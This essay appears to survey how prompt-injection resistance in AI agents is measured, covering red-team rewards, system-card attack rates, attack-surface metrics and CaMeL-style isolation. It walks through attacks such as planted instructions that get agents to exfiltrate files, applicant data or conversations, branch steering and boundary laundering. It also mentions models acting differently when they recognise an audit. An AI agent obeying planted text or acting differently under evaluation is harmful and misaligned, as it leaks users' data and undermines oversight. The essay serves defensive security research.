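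Schechter's method uses rewards to put limits on the cost to break a system. If a developer offers $5,000 for a working attack and someone sells it one, the cost to break was at most about $5,000, because a criminal could have bought the same attack. To set a lower limit, the developer offers a reward for every new vulnerability and fixes each one until the reports stop. The developer can then claim that finding another would cost at least the reward. Schechter also suggested starting with a small reward and raising it over time, so that the developer doesn't overpay for easy finds. A tester who holds out for a higher reward risks losing it to someone else.

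Bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders who report flaws, work similarly. Criminal markets also provide prices. Financial Cryptography's *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006) cites an attack on Windows that sold for $4,000. The seller offered it to anyone with the money, so the price may have been well below the cost of finding the flaw, but it still shows what a buyer had to pay to break into an unpatched machine.

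#### Why the method is harder to use for agents

The upper limit on the cost of breaking a system carries over easily from IT security. If someone sells a working attack on an email assistant for $500, $500 was enough to break it. The lower limit is much harder to establish because the developer has to fix each vulnerability, and retraining a model on a reported attack may protect it only against that wording. Reports might never stop, or they might stop because testers lost interest.

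Schechter also assumes in his $1,000 example that the thief can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts. Attacks on agents can be easy to reuse. If an attack costs $10,000 to develop and works on 2,000 people's assistants, it costs $5 per victim, plus the cost of delivering it. To judge whether an attack would be profitable, a developer therefore has to estimate how widely it transfers and how long it will keep working.

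In *Quantifying the Strength of Security Systems*, Lie and Satyanarayanan proposed a more formal contest. An independent body would inspect a product and then offer a public reward for breaking it under stated conditions. If nobody succeeded in time, the product would receive a certificate showing the conditions, the reward and the length of the contest. This would address an old complaint that vendors set arbitrary rules for their own contests and offer too little to attract skilled attackers. Lie and Satyanarayanan expected certificates to last a few years, but an agent's certificate would need to expire much sooner because its developer may replace the model or add a tool within weeks.

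#### What prize money reveals

Dividing a competition's prize pool by its number of successful attacks doesn't show what an attack cost. The 2025 competition had a prize pool of $171,800 and about 62,000 successes, or roughly $2.80 each. The 2026 competition offered $40,000 and had 8,648 successes, or about $4.60 each. This increase doesn't show that successful attacks became more expensive, because the organisers set the prize pools in advance. If participants had submitted twice as many successes, the price of each would have halved. Many people also won nothing, and some presumably took part for practice, reputation or fun.

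An unclaimed prize is evidence of security only if capable attackers knew about it and thought it worth their time. A $10,000 prize is worth about $1,000 to someone with a one in ten chance of winning it, and is less attractive if a criminal would pay more for the same attack. The rules also influence what participants look for. Nasr and colleagues' contest gave $200 to whoever found the shortest successful attack on each challenge, which encouraged people to shorten attacks that already worked.

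Red teams can also measure how hard an agent is to break by counting attempts. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the search needed a median of 13 attempts to beat the undefended Gemini agent, only 14 with Spotlighting, and 46 with PIGuard, leaving out the cases where it never succeeded. Attempts by people and programs aren't comparable, though, because a program can make hundreds in the time a person takes to write one.

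Expert hours are a better unit for human red teams, as long as the tester also counts the experts who fail. Suppose five experts each spend up to 40 hours on an agent. Three break it, after 6, 15 and 30 hours, and two run out of time. The average for the three successes is 17 hours, but the median for all five is 30 hours, or $4,500 at $150 an hour. Schechter's definition depends on the cheapest attacker, which suggests using the expert who took six hours and cost $900, although one quick success may have been luck.

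Nobody broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the scenarios. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on the model, an average of about 320 per scenario. Breaking it in those 24 scenarios would have taken more effort than participants put in, but the results don't show how much more.

### One attack found many times

A bug bounty normally pays only the first person to report a flaw. To apply that rule to agents, someone has to decide when two attacks are the same. Red teams that count every success avoid this question, but their count can be misleading because it may include the same attack several times.

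*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a red team that finds more attacks is more useful to the defender. Two automated red teams, RL-Hammer and PISmith, attacked a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% of the tasks and collected 4,282 successful attacks, while PISmith broke 68.75% and collected 7,132. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three new kinds of attack.

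The copy trained on PISmith's larger collection was easier to hijack. The most successful new attack beat it 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the other copy. PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of four comparisons across two models and two training methods.

The test was small. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that 47.5% and 27.5% are 19 and 11 tasks out of 40, and that He and colleagues chose tasks on which simple attacks had already beaten the undefended model. In the other three comparisons, the gap was one or two tasks. These results contradict the assumption that more successes always produce a better defence, but they are too weak to show that more successes usually produce a worse one.

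The likely explanation is that the red teams repeat themselves. Once an automated red team finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it earns a reward each time it reuses that trick. Both red teams had features meant to encourage variety, but these measured differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its version by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

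Removing exact duplicates doesn't solve this. Jain and colleagues found that three attacking models together produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, in three times as many battles. But the 108 successes in their main test included no exact duplicates, so the count of distinct attacks was the same as the count of successes and may include many versions of the same trick.

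#### Counting strategies

He and colleagues try to count strategies instead. For each successful attack, a language model describes how the text draws the agent away from the user's task, without details such as names and account numbers. A program turns the descriptions into lists of numbers, X, and looks for a small set of basic strategies, D, that can be mixed in amounts Γ to reproduce them. It does this by minimising

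½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

The first term is large when the mixtures reproduce the descriptions badly. The second is large when the mixtures use many strategies at once, and α sets how much this counts. Another language model then grades how fully the known strategies explain a new attack, which gives a score E between 0 and 1. The red team's extra reward for a new attack is

reward = S × (1 − E)

where S is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it doesn't. A successful rewording of an old trick might have an E of 0.9 and earn 0.1, while a successful new trick with an E of 0.2 would earn 0.8.

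He and colleagues used E to measure how well each red team's collection explained attacks it had not seen. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's average levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving early. A red team trained with the new reward reached about 0.60. He and colleagues used its attacks and an improved training method to harden agents. Persistent adaptive attackers beat these agents in at most 10% of the 40 hard cases, though the improved training method may account for some of that resistance. The E scores also depend on one language model's descriptions and another's grades, so a different pair of models might count the strategies differently.

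Even a rough grouping lets a red team estimate how much it has left to find. Ecologists use a simple rule, known as the Good–Turing estimate, to judge how likely the next animal they catch is to belong to a new species. For attacks, it becomes

chance that the next success uses a new strategy ≈ strategies seen exactly once / total successes

If a red team has 200 successes and 30 of its strategies have appeared only once, the chance that its next success will use a new strategy is about 15%, and it is probably worth continuing. If a team has 7,000 successes and only seven strategies have appeared once, the chance is about 0.1%. That team has found nearly everything its own methods can find, and further money would be better spent on a different team.

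## Attack rates published by model developers

Model developers use red teams of this kind and publish some of the results, usually in a *system card*, a document that describes a new model and the tests its developer ran on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has more than 300 pages and covers subjects from biological weapons to office work. About eight pages deal with prompt injection.

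The rates on such pages depend heavily on how the developer sets up the test. The developer chooses a *surface*, the kind of environment the agent works in, such as a code project, a web browser or a desktop that it operates through screenshots and mouse clicks. The developer also decides how many attempts the attacker gets, whether the attacks are fixed or adaptive, and whether to test the model alone or with *safeguards*, which are separate programs that scan for injections or block dangerous actions.

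### One model, with rates from 0% to 78.6%

In its card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic reported very different rates for the same model. The attacks came from Shade, an adaptive red-teaming tool made by the security company Gray Swan. These results are for extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before it acts:

| Surface | Attempts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
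|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Coding | 200 | 0% | 0% |
| Desktop | 1 | 17.8% | 9.7% |
| Desktop | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |

The rates for 200 attempts are the share of attack goals that Shade reached at least once, and they come from small tests. All the desktop rates for 200 attempts are multiples of one fourteenth, and Anthropic's later card for Claude Opus 5 lists 14 cases in the desktop test. Shade therefore probably succeeded in 11 of 14 cases without safeguards and 8 of 14 with them. The coding rates also fit a set of 40 scenarios. If Shade succeeded in none of the 40, the true rate on similar scenarios could still be up to about 7%, by the bound for zero successes.

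Anthropic's coding and desktop tests used different scenarios, and the desktop test had a stronger attacker. VentureBeat wrongly described the contrast between the results as the effect of moving the same attack from one setting to the other. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had scored 0% with extended thinking on an earlier version of the desktop test, so Anthropic asked Gray Swan for a version that would put more pressure on its models. Opus 4.6 with extended thinking also scored 0% against the earlier attacker, even after 200 attempts. The change of attacker alone therefore raised the desktop rate from 0% to 78.6%. Nobody can tell from these results how much of the gap between coding and desktop comes from the surface.

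Anthropic expects attacks to succeed less often in real use than in the tests, where the attacker had practised on Claude and the agent always came across the planted text. That is reasonable for a stranger who sends one email, but less so for an attacker who can buy access to the same model and practise on it.

Some safeguards reduce attack success much more than others. In a post on browser agents, Anthropic reported that its original safeguards reduced the success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. In the card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic also compared safeguards in a browser test with 389 scenarios and 10 attempts at each. Without extended thinking, the attacker succeeded in 11 scenarios against Opus 4.6 alone, in one with the safeguards released alongside Opus 4.5, and in three with the updated ones. The updated safeguards may be slightly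 weaker, or the difference may be chance. But they raised 15 times fewer false alarms in real use, and a company might accept attacks succeeding in two more of the 389 scenarios in exchange for that reduction.

Extended thinking has no consistent effect on resistance to attacks. It made Opus 4.6 slightly more resistant on the desktop, but on a Gray Swan benchmark of stored attacks, the attack success rate within 100 attempts was 21.7% with extended thinking and 14.8% without. Anthropic could not investigate why, because Gray Swan does not show it the scenarios or the model's responses. This also makes it hard for Anthropic to train its models on the test.

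### Checking the arithmetic for Claude Opus 5

Anthropic had replaced that benchmark with a newer one by the time it released Opus 5 in July 2026. Gray Swan built the new benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several model developers. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks from a red-teaming competition. The organisers selected attacks that worked on many models. Against Opus 5 without safeguards, an attacker succeeds 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts.

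If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rate within 15 attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.002)^15 ≈ 3.0%

Rounding can't explain the difference, since a one-attempt rate of 0.15% would still give 2.2%. Some attacks or scenarios must therefore be easier than others. The gap is wider for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which Gray Swan tested with the same attacks:

| Model | One attempt | Within 15, if all attempts were alike | Within 15, measured |
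|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 37.6% | 20.0% |

The ratio between models' attack rates also changes with the number of attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is roughly 15 times that of Opus 5 on one attempt and 10 times within 15 attempts. Anthropic quotes the 10-times figure, which is less favorable to its own model.

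This comparison of models from different developers is fairly sound because the attacks and scenarios were the same. Anthropic tested the Claude models without safeguards and the others through their public interfaces, which may have included some. Any safeguards there would have helped the competitors, so they can't account for Claude's lead. Anthropic warns that the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't comparable, because participants in the competition had attacked that model directly and the benchmark uses attacks they found.

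The benchmark still measures resistance to stored attacks. CAISI succeeded with new attacks on an earlier Claude model, so an attacker might achieve a success rate above 2.0%.

Anthropic also used adaptive attackers on Opus 5. With extended thinking, the results were:

| Surface | Attempts per scenario | Model alone | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 of 40 scenarios |
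| Desktop | 200 | 0.54% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios | 0.25% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Browser | 10 | 3.70% of attempts, 11 of 129 scenarios | 0% of attempts, 0 of 129 scenarios |

The coding and desktop attack success rates per attempt are almost equal, but all of the roughly 15 desktop successes were in one scenario, where about one attempt in 13 worked. In coding, a persistent attacker could succeed in a third of the scenarios. A developer could look for the cause of the desktop failures in that scenario, but would have to look much more widely to explain the coding failures.

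A difference of a few scenarios can easily be due to chance. When Anthropic added safeguards to Mythos 5 in the coding test, the number of scenarios with a successful attack rose from 8 to 11, although a program that scans for injections is very unlikely to have helped the attacker.

### Zero successes in the browser

The browser result, zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios, attracted the most attention and was the basis for The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The result comes from a setting called auto mode, which has two layers of safeguards. One scans the text that tools return and flags anything that looks like an injected instruction. The other blocks tool calls that look dangerous.

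Much of the protection seems to come from auto mode. Against Mythos 5 alone, the attacker succeeded in 71 of the 129 scenarios, compared with 11 for Opus 5, and auto mode reduced this to zero as well. A company that runs Opus 5 in its own harness, without these safeguards, should not expect the same result. The figures for the model alone also don't describe Claude Cowork, the Anthropic application used in the test, because it always has at least the first layer of safeguards switched on.

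No successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% on similar scenarios. Anthropic argues that the two layers fail independently because one acts on incoming text and the other on outgoing actions. An attack has to get past both layers, but both could still miss the same attacks. If each layer missed 10% of attacks, 1% would get past both with independent misses, but up to 10% would if both layers missed the same ones. An injection that resembles ordinary work and asks for an ordinary action might be hard for both layers to catch. Professional red-teamers wrote the attacks, but Anthropic doesn't say whether they revised them after testing them against auto mode.

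### Why rates from different cards don't form a trend

The Shade results in the system cards for Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 don't show which model is more resistant to hijacking. Shade succeeded in none of the coding scenarios against Opus 4.6 and in 13 of 40 against Opus 5, but it improves as it learns from earlier attacks, and neither card reports results for both models against the same version of Shade.

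Comparisons within a table are more reliable but may still favour the newest model. For the coding test on Opus 5, Anthropic tested the latest models with an attacker that had practised on a previous set. Attacks succeeded in 7.03% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5. If Opus 4.8 was in the previous set, the attacker's practice on it may explain part of the difference.

A model's published attack success rate can change even when the model doesn't. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's original results for Opus 4.5 as 4.7% on one attempt, 33.6% within 10 and 63% within 100. The card for Opus 4.6 lists Opus 4.5's rate within 100 attempts as 16.5%. Between the two reports, Anthropic and Gray Swan had corrected grading errors, and Anthropic had stopped reporting attacks by malicious users. A buyer who compared the old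 63% with Opus 4.6's 14.8% would have seen an improvement of about 48 percentage points, but the like-for-like difference was 1.7 points.

Published attack rates also depend on how the developer defines prompt injection. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, the model matches or beats Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. According to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), it also ties with Fable 5.1 for the lowest attack rate of any model on Gray Swan's benchmark. But Anthropic adds that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste into their own prompts. The card for Opus 5 defined prompt injection as an instruction hidden in tool results, so pasted text doesn't count.

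For the email assistant, the difference is whether it opens a message itself or the user pastes it into the chat. The attacker and the possible harm may be the same in both cases. Anthropic mentioned the weakness in the card's summary, where readers were likely to see it, but Digital Matters could not find a figure for how large the weakness is.

### When one product contains two models

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes the company's newest models as one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. Fable is for general use, and Mythos is for approved organisations that need help with subjects such as cybersecurity. This arrangement began with Fable 5, whose safeguards passed requests in Anthropic's apps to Opus 4.8 when they detected a sensitive subject.

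In the coding test, attacks succeeded in 0.45% of attempts on Mythos 5 and 7.03% of those on Opus 4.8, so a user of Fable 5 could get either level of resistance, depending on the subject of the request. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. A rate for the main model alone can therefore leave out the weakest part of the product.

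### What OpenAI and Google publish

OpenAI reports robustness scores, for which higher is better. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives GPT-6 Sol's October scores as 99.99% on direct attacks and 97.13% on indirect ones. GPT-6 Luna scored 95.80% on indirect attacks. Cross took both indirect scores from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's card.

If the scores are the share of attacks that failed, attackers succeeded 2.87% of the time against Sol and 4.20% against Luna. Attacks on Luna therefore worked almost one and a half times as often, even though the two scores are close. The gap between Sol's direct and indirect scores is harder to interpret. The direct test checks whether the model follows its developer's instructions when a user contradicts them, and those attacks may have been easier to resist.

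Sol's 2.87% also isn't comparable to Opus 5's 2.0%, because attackers had up to 15 attempts against Opus 5 and the attacks were different. For GPT-5.2, an earlier model, VentureBeat found that OpenAI published benchmark scores but no attack rates by surface or number of attempts. Without those rates, a buyer can't work out what a persistent attacker could do.

Google published even less about Gemini 3. It claimed the model was more resistant to prompt injections than earlier models but gave no absolute rates. A 30% reduction in successful attacks, for example, could mean a fall from 10% to 7% or from 90% to 63%. Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Opus 4.5* that Google described tests of Gemini 3 Pro without giving the results, and added that Anthropic sometimes does this too. The 2.4% rate for Gemini 4's Carbon model comes from PromptArmor, not Google.

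| Published result | What it counts | Sound comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5: 2.0% | Success within 15 attempts using stored attacks, without safeguards | Most other models on the same Gray Swan benchmark |
| Claude Opus 5: 0 of 129 | Browser scenarios where any of 10 attempts succeeded, with auto mode | Other Claude models in the same test |
| GPT-6 Sol: 97.13% | Score for resisting indirect injection | GPT-6 Luna on the same test |
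| Gemini 3: no rate | Improvement over earlier Gemini models | None |

### What outside testers add

Claude models led the Gray Swan comparison that Anthropic published, but in PromptArmor's independent benchmark of the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 was easier to hijack than GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Carbon. The two tests used different attacks, tasks and model versions, so their results don't contradict each other, but buyers can't assume that the leader in one developer's card will also lead in other tests.

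Outsiders can also measure things that developers leave out. The security company Reco found that Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 had nearly identical safety scores in its tests, but 61% of Fable's responses were empty, compared with 1% of Opus's. Opus usually explained why it was refusing. Fable's classifiers may have blocked many of the requests because of their subject, in which case its score partly measures the classifiers rather than the model's ability to ignore planted text. A company would also want to know how often the agent returns nothing during legitimate work.

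Some weaknesses appear only when someone attacks the finished product. Days after Anthropic launched Cowork, PromptArmor hid a prompt injection in a file and got the agent to send a user's confidential files to an attacker. VentureBeat explains that the agent sent them through Anthropic's own web address, which Cowork's network rules allowed. The attack worked on Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. A lower attack success rate would have made the theft less likely, but blocking that route would have stopped it even when the model was fooled.

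### Self-reporting and audit

Conventional IT security distinguishes between a supplier's description of its own security and an outsider's check. In the UK's Cyber Essentials scheme, a company at the basic level answers a questionnaire about its controls, while at the "Plus" level an assessor also tests its systems. Many cloud suppliers commission a SOC 2 Type 2 report, for which an auditor examines evidence that the supplier's controls worked over a period of months. These assessors aren't fully independent, since the supplier pays them and has a say in what they examine, but they work to published criteria and sign the result.

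Gray Swan supplies the attacker for some of the tests in Anthropic's system cards and runs one of the benchmarks, but Anthropic chooses which tests to report and writes up the results. No outside standard requires Anthropic to repeat last year's tests. It dropped attacks by malicious users from its figures, retired a benchmark on which its models had scored well for several releases, and published the card for Opus 5 before it had results from its usual bug bounty. It gave a reason for each decision. VentureBeat accepted the reason for dropping malicious users but pointed out that the change made it harder to compare years.

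A developer with this much freedom could keep only the tests that make its models look good. Anthropic shows little sign of having done so with the desktop test. The earlier attacker never succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, and Anthropic replaced it with one that succeeded in most cases. Publishing such figures can bring bad press. Opus 4.5 had lower rates than its competitors, but The Decoder still ran a headline saying that it "falls to strong attacks alarmingly often". Google's general claim about Gemini 3 included no rate that a headline could quote.

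Developers also have advantages over outside testers. They can switch off safeguards to measure what each one contributes, run thousands of attempts, and test a model before release. An outsider who attacks the public product may not know whether an attack failed because of the model itself or a separate filter.

Only someone with inside access could check the most serious doubts. Anthropic states that the 129 browser environments never appear in training, but its models may have trained on similar attacks, and an auditor would need to see the training data to judge how similar. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of alignment-audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5 was 32%. Those audits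 look for misbehaviour by the model, not hijacking, so they don't show that the injection rates are too low. But an auditor could ask Anthropic to rerun the injection tests in settings that look more like real work.

An IT audit would need two changes to be useful for agents. The auditor would have to attack the system as well as confirm that its safeguards are switched on, because a working safeguard can still miss an attack. The results would also have to expire sooner. An audit of Opus 5 in August 2026 would have been out of date for anyone who upgraded in late September to Opus 5.5, which turned out to be more easily misled by pasted text.

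## Measuring the design: reachable privileges and guarantees

Testers have to repeat an injection test whenever a developer changes the model. Other facts about an agent, such as which tools it can call and whose text reaches it, depend only on its design. An analyst can determine these without running an attack, and most stay true when the model changes.

### The attack surface

IT security has had a measure of this kind, the attack surface, for years. *An Approach to Measuring A System’s Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) defined a program's attack surface as everything an attacker can use to send data into the program or get data out. It has three parts. Methods are the pieces of code where data enters or leaves the program. Channels are connections, such as network sockets. Untrusted data items are stored data, such as files, that both the program and an attacker can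 reach.

A simple count would treat a minor function like one that controls the whole machine, so each item has a weight:

contribution = damage potential / effort

For a method, damage potential is the privilege it runs with, and effort reflects the access rights an attacker must first obtain. The analyst adds up the contributions separately for methods, channels and data. In the Cyrus mail server, for example, every method runs with a privilege rated 4. Anyone can reach 75 of the entry and exit points (effort 1), 35 need a user's login (effort 3) and 37 need an administrator's (effort 4):

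75 × 4/1 + 35 × 4/3 + 37 × 4/4 ≈ 384

A rival server, Courier, scored 522, although the terms printed for it add up to 474. Courier did better on channels, so an administrator has to decide which total matters more.

The weights are a matter of judgement, and changing them can reverse a ranking. With one set of weights, the file server ProFTPD scored 350 and its competitor Wu-FTPD scored 445. With another set, which ranked the privileges in the same order but spaced them differently, ProFTPD scored 1,785 and Wu-FTPD scored 1,672.

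A smaller attack surface is also not always safer. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) points out that uninstalling security software shrinks the surface. On an agent, a filter that scans incoming mail for injections would count as an entry point, so removing it would shrink the surface as well.

### The surface of a small agent

Suppose the email assistant has four tools, and an analyst rates the damage each could do from 1 to 5. Only the user can call the tools directly, so a stranger would have to log in as the user, which the analyst rates as effort 4. But if the model follows planted text, the stranger only has to send an email, which is effort 1.

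| Tool | Damage potential | Contribution if the attacker must log in | Contribution if planted text works |
|---|---|---|---|
| fetch_page | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| read_mail | 3 | 0.75 | 3 |
| save_note | 3 | 0.75 | 3 |
| send_mail | 5 | 1.25 | 5 |
| Total | | 3 | 12 |

The channels are incoming mail and the web, which are open to anyone, and the user's login. With a damage potential of 1 each, they add up to 1 + 1 + 0.25 = 2.25. The stored data are the mailbox, which anyone can write to, and the agent's notes. They add up to 1.25 if only the user can write to the notes, or 2 if planted text lets anyone do so.

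In conventional software, an analyst can look up the access rights that determine the effort an attack takes. For an agent, that effort also depends on how well the model resists injections, which nobody can read from the configuration. Dehghantanha advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. This assumption gives higher figures, which don't change when the developer replaces the model.

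Adding up the tools also hides what they can do together. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a file reader and an email sender, which are harmless separately but can be used together to steal data. In the table, removing either read_mail or save_note lowers the total from 12 to 9, but only removing read_mail stops an attacker from having the agent forward private messages. The total can also go out of date, because some agents discover new tools as they work.

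### Privilege-escalation distance

Dehghantanha proposes a measure that follows the route from one tool to the next. The analyst draws a graph in which the nodes are stages of the agent's work and the arrows show which stages can influence which. If U is the set of untrusted inputs and Π the set of privileged actions, the *privilege-escalation distance* (PED) is the number of arrows on the shortest route from any member of U to any member of Π:

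PED = min dist(u, π), for u in U and π in Π

A higher distance should mean more barriers for the attacker. A simple graph of the email assistant has five nodes:

incoming email → read_mail → model → send_mail

model → fetch_page

If send_mail is the only privileged action, the distance is 3. The developer then requires the user to approve each outgoing message:

incoming email → read_mail → model → approval → send_mail

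The distance is now 4. But the attacker may not need send_mail, because fetching a page can also send data out if the agent puts private text in the web address. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which planted text made the app leak the user's conversations through the address of an invisible image. If the analyst counts fetch_page as privileged too, the distance is 3 both before and after the change, because the approval step blocks only one of the two routes.

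Dehghantanha gives every arrow a weight of 1 unless the analyst specifies otherwise, so by default the distance doesn't reflect how strong each barrier is. Suppose planted text persuades the model 10% of the time. If a careful user approves 2% of malicious messages and a tired one approves 90%, the attack would succeed 0.2% of the time with the careful user and 9% with the tired one, but the distance is 4 in both cases. The distance would also rise by one if the developer added a program that only reformatted the text.

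An analyst can fix this by giving each arrow a length of −ln(p), where p is the chance that the attack gets past that step. The shortest route is then the most likely one. In this example, its length is 2.3 without approval, 2.4 with the tired user and 6.2 with the careful one. *ATAG* (2025), a method for drawing attack graphs of agent applications, also calculates a risk for each path. But the probabilities must come from tests or guesses, so the analyst can no longer work out the whole answer from the design alone.

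### From a rate to a guarantee

Some designs aim to make certain attacks impossible. The best-studied is CaMeL, whose code Google Research released in 2025. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. A planning model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, but never untrusted text such as emails or web pages. It writes a short program containing the tool calls the agent will make. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text and returns results such as a summary, but it can't call tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, records where each value came from and checks every tool call against the developer's policies.

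If a user asks for a summary of unread mail, the program calls read_mail, passes the messages to the quarantined model and displays the result. An email with a planted command to forward private messages may fool the quarantined model, but the program contains no call to send_mail, and nothing in the email can add one.

*Control-flow integrity* means that an agent's tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. This guarantee covers every possible wording of an attack, whereas even a test in which no attack succeeds gives only an upper bound on the success rate of similar attacks.

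The guarantee holds only if the user's request is trustworthy, so it doesn't help a user who pastes a hostile email into the request. The tool descriptions also have to be trustworthy, because the planning model reads them. Finally, the interpreter has to track data correctly, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies cases where CaMeL's does not. For example, a program might start with the answer "no" and change it to "yes" if an email contains a certain word. If the answer stays "no", it reveals that the email doesn't contain the word, but the interpreter may still label the answer as trusted.

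Some attacks remain possible even if all these assumptions hold. Planted text can make the summary false, and if the plan sends a message to an address found in an email, the attacker may be able to choose the address. CaMeL's policies can block some of these attacks, for example by stopping the plan from sending private data to anyone without permission to read it, but someone has to write those policies.

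An attacker can also influence which part of the plan the agent follows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a screen. Plans for these agents need many branches, such as one for closing a cookie banner if it appears. The researchers put a fake cookie banner in an advertisement, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site while following only steps in the plan. They call this *branch steering*, and their attacks could get past both extra checks they tried.

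### When agents call other agents

A system that combines agents can be unsafe even if each agent has its own guarantee. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three CaMeL agents: a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack, and the database contained a planted instruction. The coordinator's planning model did not receive the instruction, but the program it wrote copied the instruction into the request to the notification agent. That agent's planning model treated the request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

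Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*. They also prove that it can happen in any hierarchy of two or more such agents if a tool returns untrusted data and users can ask for one tool's result to be passed to another. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request that one agent sends another into a trusted message and a set of values that the receiving planning model can't read. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output.

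They tested it on a version of AgentDojo that splits the tools among several agents, with 949 attacked tasks for each model and setting:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

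None of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, with or without multi-CaMeL. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and an adaptive attacker might well find one that works on the unprotected model. The reason to trust multi-CaMeL is the argument about its design. Its test result is useful mainly as a check that the software has no obvious hole.

The argument covers only systems in which each agent takes requests from a single parent, and does not yet extend to agents that message each other freely or share a memory. Multi-CaMeL also uses CaMeL's interpreter, so it makes the same errors in tracking data. The tests used no policies on where data could go, so they provide little evidence about attacks that change only the content of a permitted message.

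### What the guarantee costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested Multi-CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks from a benchmark called AssetOpsBench. On average across five models, putting CaMeL in each agent reduced task success by 21.6 percentage points. Multi-CaMeL, which also protects the messages between agents, reduced it by another 3.2 points, for a total of about 25. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the total reduction was about 14 points.

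Most of the failures occurred because the planning model has to commit to a program before it sees any data. If a tool's output shows that the task needs another step, an ordinary agent can add that step, but a CaMeL agent can't unless its program already allowed for it. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) adds that CaMeL's programs can't define their own functions, which limits what the planning model can write.

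The performance loss is larger for agents that operate a screen. Foerster and colleagues report that their design keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. This figure comes from 109 desktop tasks that an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without isolation. With isolation, the agent completed 57% of them in at least one of five attempts and 28% on the first attempt. The lower figure would be more relevant to a user who needs the task done once.

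### Measuring least privilege

*Least privilege* is the principle that a component should have only the permissions its task needs. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) turns this principle into a measurement for the defences that decide whether an agent's tool calls may run.

In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The agent has to change payment 7 to the new amount. An injection in the notice asks it to redirect payment 6 to the attacker, using the same tool. If the agent ignores the injection, the attack fails, and the test never shows whether the defence would have allowed the call. Ajar therefore presents the defence with many calls that the agent didn't make and records which ones it would allow. The main score is

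over-privilege leakage = weight of unneeded calls allowed / weight of unneeded calls presented

The weights are 1 for reading data, 3 for a reversible action that affects someone else, 9 for an irreversible action that affects only the user, and 27 for an irreversible action that affects someone else or moves money. Suppose Ajar presents two unneeded reads, one wrong change to a payment and one transfer to an attacker, with a total weight of 32. A defence that blocks only the transfer has a leakage of 5/32, or 16%, while one that blocks everything except the transfer has a leakage of 27/32, or 84%. Because a defence that blocked every call would have zero leakage, a second score, sufficiency, measures the share of needed calls that the defence allows.

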